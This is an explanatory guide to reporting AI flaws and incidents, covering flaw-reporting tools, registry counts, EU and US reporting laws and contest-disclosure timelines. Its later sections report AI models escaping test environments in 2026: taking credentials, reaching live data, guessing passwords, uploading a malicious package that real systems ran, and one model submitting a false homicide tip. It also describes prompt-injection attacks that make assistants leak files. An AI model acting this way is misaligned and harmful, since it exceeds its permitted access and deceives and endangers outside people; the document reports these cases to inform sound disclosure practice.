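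Carnegie Mellon University announced in July 2026 that FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, where CERT/CC and the university's AI security response team review incoming reports. This working connection matters more than the number of names on the list. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) had called for a new centre to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI provides software for that job but no staff, so CERT/CC's reviewers do part of the work.

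There seems to have been no later announcement that full delivery works. Until there is one, a finder should also write to each developer directly and ask for an acknowledgement.

### Filing one contest finding

The attack from the last example makes an AI assistant forward private files. The organiser reports it to developers A, B, C and D on 1 March 2027 and plans to publish on 30 May. Contest entrants used it only in a test environment, so it has caused no harm yet. An attacker could still use it, so it is a vulnerability in FLARE-AI's terms.

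| Field | Private report, 1 March | Public entry, 30 May |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Exact model versions, and whether entrants used a website, an API or another company's product | The same, with the versions that have since passed the repair test |
| Description | Full account with the attack text | General account, without the text while it still works on a hosted model |
| Evidence | Transcripts, session identifiers, trials and successes for each model | Trials and successes before and after the repair |
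| Harm so far | None known | None known, or a link to the incident |
| Disclosure | "We will publish on 30 May 2027" | The date each developer received the report, and its response |
| Identifiers | Any CVE ID, and the hash of this report | The same, with links to the contest paper and any CERT/CC note |

Session identifiers are easy to forget, but they let a developer find the exchange in its own logs. The FLARE-AI example gives the timing as a range, "Short-term (1-30 days)", so the organiser should also write the exact publication date in the description.

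Choosing recipients is the riskiest step because the software may suggest public databases along with developers. The organiser should check the list and remove any recipient that would publish the report. On 1 March the report goes to the four developers and CERT/CC, which can look for other affected companies and try to reach C, the developer that has not answered. The organiser keeps the downloaded file unchanged so that it will still match its hash later.

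A CVE ID is worth requesting for this finding because the attack exposes private data, although the numbering authority may refuse.

On 30 May the organiser files the public entry with AVID, which accepts vulnerabilities that have not hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database would be a poor first choice, even though its form accepts vulnerabilities, because readers might mistake a successful attack in a test environment for a real incident. The organiser also sends the AVID link to CERT/CC and the holders of the CVE records so that all the records link to each other.

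Suppose that on 12 August a law firm announces that its AI assistant forwarded clients' files after reading a stranger's email. That is an incident, so anyone can now submit it to the AI Incident Database, with the firm's statement or a news report as the source. The submission should cite the AVID entry and the CVE ID. Once the incident has a number, the organiser adds that number to the AVID entry.

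The organiser can describe that link as "the same flaw" if the email contains the contest attack or a close rewording, and if the firm was using a version on which the attack worked. If all anyone knows is that an assistant forwarded files, the evidence supports only "similar to". Careless wording could lead readers to blame the contest's publication for an unrelated attack, or to see one known weakness as the cause of every leak.

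If the firm had instead reported the incident to the organiser on 10 April, during the embargo, the report would have suggested that attackers already knew about the flaw. The organiser would have told the developers and CERT/CC that day and warned users earlier than planned. A firm that did not want publicity could have sent its account to MITRE.

### What the totals measure

Registry record counts, which people often quote as the number of times AI went wrong, can also include research and policy items. Of the 354 records in the Orca archive, Mynavi News counts 138 incidents, 85 pieces of research, 70 policy items, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. Only 127 records, or 36%, involve confirmed harm. The largest category is governance and policy, which includes new regulations.

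The 25,824 records on ai-incidents.eu are even further from a count of events. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* explains that several records may describe the same event because the site combines overlapping collections. The site does label whether a claim comes from a vendor, an affected person or an independent investigation, which would help a reader judge a single entry.

The dates of new entries can also mislead. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's front page showed a Kansas case, based on a news report from October 2022, in which a police lieutenant used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. A rise in new entries may therefore mean that editors are adding older cases. The case also shows that the database includes a wide range of events as AI incidents, since the harm came mostly from the lieutenant's misuse of his access.

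Most entries begin with press coverage, which favours some kinds of harm. The database recorded 346 incidents for 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*. A fake voice call with a victim makes a clear news story, but reporters may never hear about an agent that quietly sends a file to the wrong address. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) judged in *Message Incoming* that publicly reported incidents were likely a small fraction of the total.

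Comparing products requires a denominator, such as the number of users or conversations, which registries do not have. ChatGPT appeared in 35 of the 2025 incidents and Claude, Gemini and Grok in 11 each, while most entries named no AI system. If one product had a billion users and 35 incidents, and a rival had 50 million users and 11 incidents, the first would have 3.5 incidents per 100 million users and the second would have 22. The first would be about six times safer by this measure despite having three times as many entries, provided the press had noticed both equally.

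Comparing two registries can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both miss. If one lists *a* incidents, the other lists *b* and they share *m*, the total is about *a* × *b* / *m*, provided that appearing in one does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. With 300 and 200 incidents and 60 in common, the estimate is 1,000, of which the two lists contain 440. But AI registries draw on many of the same newspapers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The calculation also leaves out incidents that never reach any newspaper.

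Registries vary as much in how they check incidents as in how they count them. A registry that works from news reports mostly depends on journalists to have checked the facts. ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, investigates every report that reaches its network for medical device problems, tells the person who filed it what it found, and alerts manufacturers to serious risks. In August 2026 it expanded the network to cover AI tools in healthcare (ECRI, 2026). This approach is closer to what a contest organiser would want, but it requires engineers and clinicians, and ECRI's network has been running since 1972.

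ECRI also asked 124 people, mostly in safety and quality roles, about AI errors over the past year. Nine per cent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care, and 35% did not know whether they had seen a wrong output. These are shares of respondents, not of AI uses, so they still give no error rate, but they suggest that many incidents go unreported because nobody notices them.

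### Whether registries change behaviour

The AI Incident Database has influenced how people discuss AI failures. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), written by the database's founder, lists a Guardian report on deepfake fraud that drew on the database's analysis, and an OECD reporting format that was built partly on its work and led to work on international standards. These examples don't show whether developers repeated fewer mistakes.

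The plan was for companies and governments to collect and share their own incident data, with the database as one part of a larger network. Eight years later, McGregor says that network "has not materialized in the way we hoped". The engineers who built a system are best placed to explain its failures, but they contribute least. The database's editors are still revising their rules for what to include.

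According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, when AI agents recently broke out of tests and into outside companies, the public found out only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the breached companies and government evaluators. Registries can keep records of such cases for later comparison, but they did not bring these to light.

Supporters of AI incident registries usually point to aviation, where the systematic study of accidents has made flying much safer. But AI registries lack aviation's government crash investigations, confidential reporting by airlines and pilots, and data on how many miles people fly. The comparison is a stronger argument for building that whole system for AI than for keeping a list of news reports.

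The evidence from software security is better but indirect. Longpre and colleagues cite research finding that public disclosure of vulnerabilities greatly accelerated companies' patches. Publication put the pressure on those companies, and an organiser can publish without a registry. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and they name this as future work.

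A contest could provide some of the missing evidence. An organiser with 200 low-risk findings could report all of them to the developers, then choose 100 at random to file with CERT/CC as well. If developers fixed those 100 faster than the rest, or if more companies fixed them, the filing would probably be the reason. It would be wrong to withhold serious findings from the registry for such a test.

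On present evidence, the strongest reasons to file are practical. An identifier prevents confusion, and CERT/CC may reach a company the organiser missed. The record may also outlast the contest, though that depends on who pays for it. Croxton and colleagues warned that the OECD and AI Incident Database collections both rely on their hosts' continued support. The AI Incident Database seeks donations from visitors, but anyone can download the whole collection. An organiser should keep a copy of every entry and deposit another with a library or university.

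### The case against collecting everything

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping registry requirements would be cumbersome for companies and could produce information of little use. He preferred to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

Filing reports this way can also burden the organisations that receive them. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded Humane Intelligence PBC, told Knight that FLARE-AI could be useful but that such schemes have to cope with a flood of minor reports and need credible organisations behind them. After a surge of poor AI-written reports, Apple limited how many a researcher could file, and an Italian start-up then could not report a serious macOS vulnerability, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. A form that sends one weak report to ten organisations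 would make the problem worse. Security researchers asked the FLARE-AI team for software to detect near-duplicates, but the team's published list of major changes does not include it.

Companies also fear lawsuits. A detailed internal account of how a product hurt someone would be highly valuable evidence for the injured person's lawyers, and courts can order a company to hand it over. McGregor considers this fear the main reason companies do not share incidents. He points to a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar cases pending.

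Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national AI incident database, took the opposite view. She told Bloomberg Government that a company must show in court that it acted reasonably, and that a record of reporting incidents and making improvements is evidence that it did.

Both can be right, because the record helps a company that fixed a problem it knew about and hurts one that did nothing. A company cannot know in advance whether it will fix a problem, especially when a flaw in a model has no reliable fix, so its lawyers will tend to advise silence. McGregor suggests that they instead turn incidents into engineering requirements, which would improve the product without publicly documenting the harm. That may be realistic, but other companies could then make the same mistake.

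Legal protection for reports would address the fear more directly. Robusto argues in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* that only legislation can guarantee confidentiality, and that registries without such a guarantee mostly hold cases the media has already covered. The proposal he wrote with Croxton would have created a voluntary federal hub at an estimated cost of $10 million to $25 million a year.

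Jeanmarie and Thierer disagree less than they seem to, because Jeanmarie would require reports only of grave events, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure, and leave reporting of near misses voluntary. The harder disagreement is over who has to take part in reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that reporting by the large developers is not enough. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration in June 2026 of a computer worm powered by AI models that anyone can run locally. If such a worm spread, no AI company would have the logs, so the first reports would have to come from victims or researchers.

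McGregor advises governments to start by collecting security incidents, where they have decades of practice and companies object less, and to label the collection clearly so that nobody mistakes it for a record of all AI harm. Reports of bias, false medical notes and harmful advice would have to come later, although the CVE system already leaves these cases out.

A bill introduced in June 2026 would go further by creating a voluntary NIST programme to collect AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database, according to the House Science Committee's summary, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Members of the FLARE-AI team advised on the bill. The summary does not limit who may report, but the office of Rep. Deborah Ross, one of the sponsors, describes a programme through which AI developers can disclose vulnerabilities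 in their own models. A contest organiser would need a programme that also accepts reports from people other than the developer. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

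## Reporting to governments while details are withheld

Filing with a registry is voluntary, but a company may have a legal duty to tell a government about a vulnerability or incident during an embargo. An embargo is a private agreement, so it cannot suspend that duty. A contest's terms should therefore allow any report the law requires and ask the company to tell the organiser when it makes one.

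### What four laws require

Three of the laws below are in force in December 2026. New York's starts on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Time limit | Who may see the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability, or a severe incident affecting a product's security | Early warning in 24 hours and full notification in 72; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for an incident | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
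| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government |
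| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Cyber Resilience Act matters most for ordinary software, and a chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls outside it. The act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), but most of its other rules do not apply until December 2027. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says the duties cover products that were already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, adds that they continue after the manufacturer stops supporting a product.

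The reporting period starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation. Addleshaw Goddard warns that a customer complaint or a media report can start it, so an email from a contest organiser could too. According to TechTarget, routine bugs and vulnerabilities that the manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them do not trigger reporting. The act treats a vulnerability as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it on a system without the owner's permission, so an entrant's attack in a contest's test environment does not start the reporting period.

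A manufacturer reports once, through a shared EU platform. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the report goes to the response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally to ENISA at the same time. The response team passes it to its counterparts wherever the product is available. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the vulnerability and how to protect themselves, so it cannot maintain an embargo by informing only the authorities.

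California's law has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, also lets members of the public report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's, so an organiser who files as a member of the public cannot assume that anyone will read the report. Reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office can share them with legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may omit what a company considers a trade secret. The public gets anonymised totals once a year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

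AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term covers theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. An attack that makes an assistant leak private files would not normally qualify.

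According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, which runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has grounds to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't postpone the report by prolonging its investigation. These reports are also confidential. New York's anonymised yearly reports start on 1 January 2028, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation.

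### Should governments hold unfixed vulnerabilities?

A government that hears early can warn hospitals or power companies when the manufacturer may not know they are at risk, and can help several countries respond together. To show what early warning might prevent, *Policy Pulse* cites a vulnerability in Cisco's networking software that attackers exploited about two months before it became public. How much a 24-hour reporting rule would have helped depends on when Cisco learned of the attacks.

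Collecting the reports in one place is risky because a thief could learn from them which products have unfixed weaknesses. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu warns in *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) that a leak would turn the system into "a shopping list for attackers". The Commission has adopted rules that let the response team that first receives a report delay sharing it if the information is too sensitive, a recipient cannot keep it secure, or the platform itself is compromised or out of service. A delay for the last reason would keep new reports away from an intruder but would not help with reports already stolen.

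Manufacturers can reduce the damage by limiting what they submit. The Commission expects them to add detail as their investigation advances, according to guidance quoted by TechTarget, so a first warning does not need to contain a working exploit. But a product's name can help an attacker, as the libpng example showed.

Some governments could also use the reports to carry out attacks. According to *Policy Pulse*, an executive order of June 2026 directs several US bodies to set up a clearinghouse that will check AI-found vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. One of these bodies is the National Security Agency, which defends American systems but also spies on foreign ones. It could use the vulnerabilities it is supposed to help fix for spying. There seems to be no public case of a government using a Cyber Resilience Act report for an attack, but the reporting duty is less than three months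 old and such a case would probably stay secret.

The EU's trigger reasonably addresses both worries. By the time a manufacturer has to report, at least one attacker already knows about the vulnerability, so secrecy has partly failed and a warning is more useful. A rule covering every unfixed vulnerability would be much harder to justify, because it would create a larger store of weaknesses that attackers may not know about. An organiser who voluntarily shares results with a government takes on the same risk. Two government institutes hold all the working attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contest.

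The organiser also loses control over what the government later publishes. *Policy Pulse* reports that one of those two institutes, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was told after the June order to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

### AI models that left their tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Other developers then found that their models had broken into real companies during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open by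 mistake.

In one case, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
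| Three break-ins by Claude | April 2026 onwards | 24 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by Claude | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| One break-in by Meta's model | Not public | When Irregular notified Meta | 5 August |
| Three break-ins by Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Late July at the latest | 18 September |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 8–9 October |

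Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three cases the next day, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. To protect the organisations, it withheld their names and most of the transcripts. This was sensible because outsiders could still learn what had gone wrong, but not which organisations to attack.

Reporting quickly made the first account less reliable, though. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed the January break-in, which the company found while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than failures of the model's values, largely because Claude had described its surroundings as simulated. In September, it concluded that Claude had discounted strong evidence that the surroundings were real and had acted recklessly. An early report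 should therefore separate the established facts (dates, systems, damage) from an explanation that may change.

Meta confirmed its AI model's break-in at another company on the day The Information reported it, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta had learned of the break-in from Irregular, and that it promised a full account once it had the facts.

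Google took longer and also confirmed its incidents only after a press report, this time in The Wall Street Journal. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular's statement that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, at least seven weeks earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google had contacted the affected companies, and a spokesperson said it had notified authorities.

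Google saw no need for an announcement because, it said, its safety checks had worked as intended (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). This is unconvincing because Gemini stopped only after it identified the companies as real, and by then it had guessed one company's password and used login details belonging to two others. Google did tell the victims, which mattered most, but the public also had an interest in knowing that a fourth large developer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had the same problem with the same testing partner.

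California's law probably did not require a report of any of these break-ins, because nobody seems to have been hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe. The companies' own judgement and the press largely determined when the public found out.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to have seen someone matching a description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

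Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police published their own statement in the interests of transparency, before Anthropic's report came out on 9 October. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified every government agency affected by similar cases, according to Anderson (2026), *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

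Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 days of the 81-day delay, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have affected only the last nine. If either law had covered a false tip, those nine days would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit. To shorten the first 72 days, a developer has to monitor its tests while they run. A contest organiser whose entrants use AI agents has the same problem, and should check each day's network logs for outside addresses before the next day's attacks begin.

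### The European Commission's questions

Anthropic and OpenAI both told the Commission about their break-ins before going public, officials said on 31 July (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission later sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments.

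On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission has confirmed only the requests. It can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it gained this power on 2 August 2026, after the break-ins in the table.

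The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the act does not cover what a model does in a test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources also argued that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

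The second argument looks stronger. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that arise from developing a model as well as from selling it. The act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, although lawyers could dispute whether that phrase covers a test that reached the real world by accident. The exemption also ends when a model goes on sale, and Haiku 4.5 was already on the market, so it would not have covered a test like the Philadelphia one in Europe.

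Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a developer that relies on the exemption takes the risk that its tests will not stay contained. Reporting any test that reaches an outside system is safer, and the report can leave out the attack method.

### A finding that attackers exploit on day 12

Suppose a contest reveals that the AI assistant in a desktop email program will run commands hidden in a message. An Irish company makes the program and sells it across the EU. The assistant uses a frontier model from a Californian developer. The organiser reports the vulnerability privately to both companies on 1 March 2027, with publication set for 31 March.

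At 10:00 on Saturday 13 March, day 12, the email company receives logs from a French customer showing that a stranger has used the vulnerability to steal mail.

| When | Who acts | What they do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March, from 10:00 | Email company | Tells the organiser and the model developer, and advises affected users to switch off the assistant | Contest terms; Cyber Resilience Act for the users |
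| 14 March, by 10:00 | Email company | Sends an early warning through the EU platform | Cyber Resilience Act, 24 hours |
| 16 March, by 10:00 | Email company | Sends the full notification | Cyber Resilience Act, 72 hours |
| 19 March | Email company | Releases a fix | Its own decision |
| 20 March at the latest | Organiser | Publishes a notice, without the attack text | Contest terms, which allow seven days once attacks begin |
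| 2 April at the latest | Email company | Sends the final report | Cyber Resilience Act, 14 days after the fix |

The early warning goes to the Irish response team and ENISA, then to the teams in France and the other countries where the program is on sale. None of this requires the organiser's consent. The theft may also count as a severe incident, which requires a separate final report within a month.

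The organiser has no duty under the Cyber Resilience Act because it does not make the product. The act does not oblige the customer to report the vulnerability either, though data-protection law may require the customer to report the stolen mail.

The model developer has to check three laws. A theft of mail that injures no one is not a critical safety incident in California or in New York, where the RAISE Act will have been in force for ten weeks. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer must decide whether the theft is a serious incident and, if so, report it without undue delay. If the developer later discovered that it had lost control of the model and that someone had been injured as a result, it would have to report this within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. If there were a continuing danger to life, it would have to report within 24 hours to the police or another suitable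 authority.

If the organiser had seen the attack first instead, perhaps on a decoy server, the email company's 24 hours would start only when the company found out. An organiser who waited until Monday morning to tell the company would delay the official warning by two days, and customers would spend the weekend using an assistant they could have switched off.
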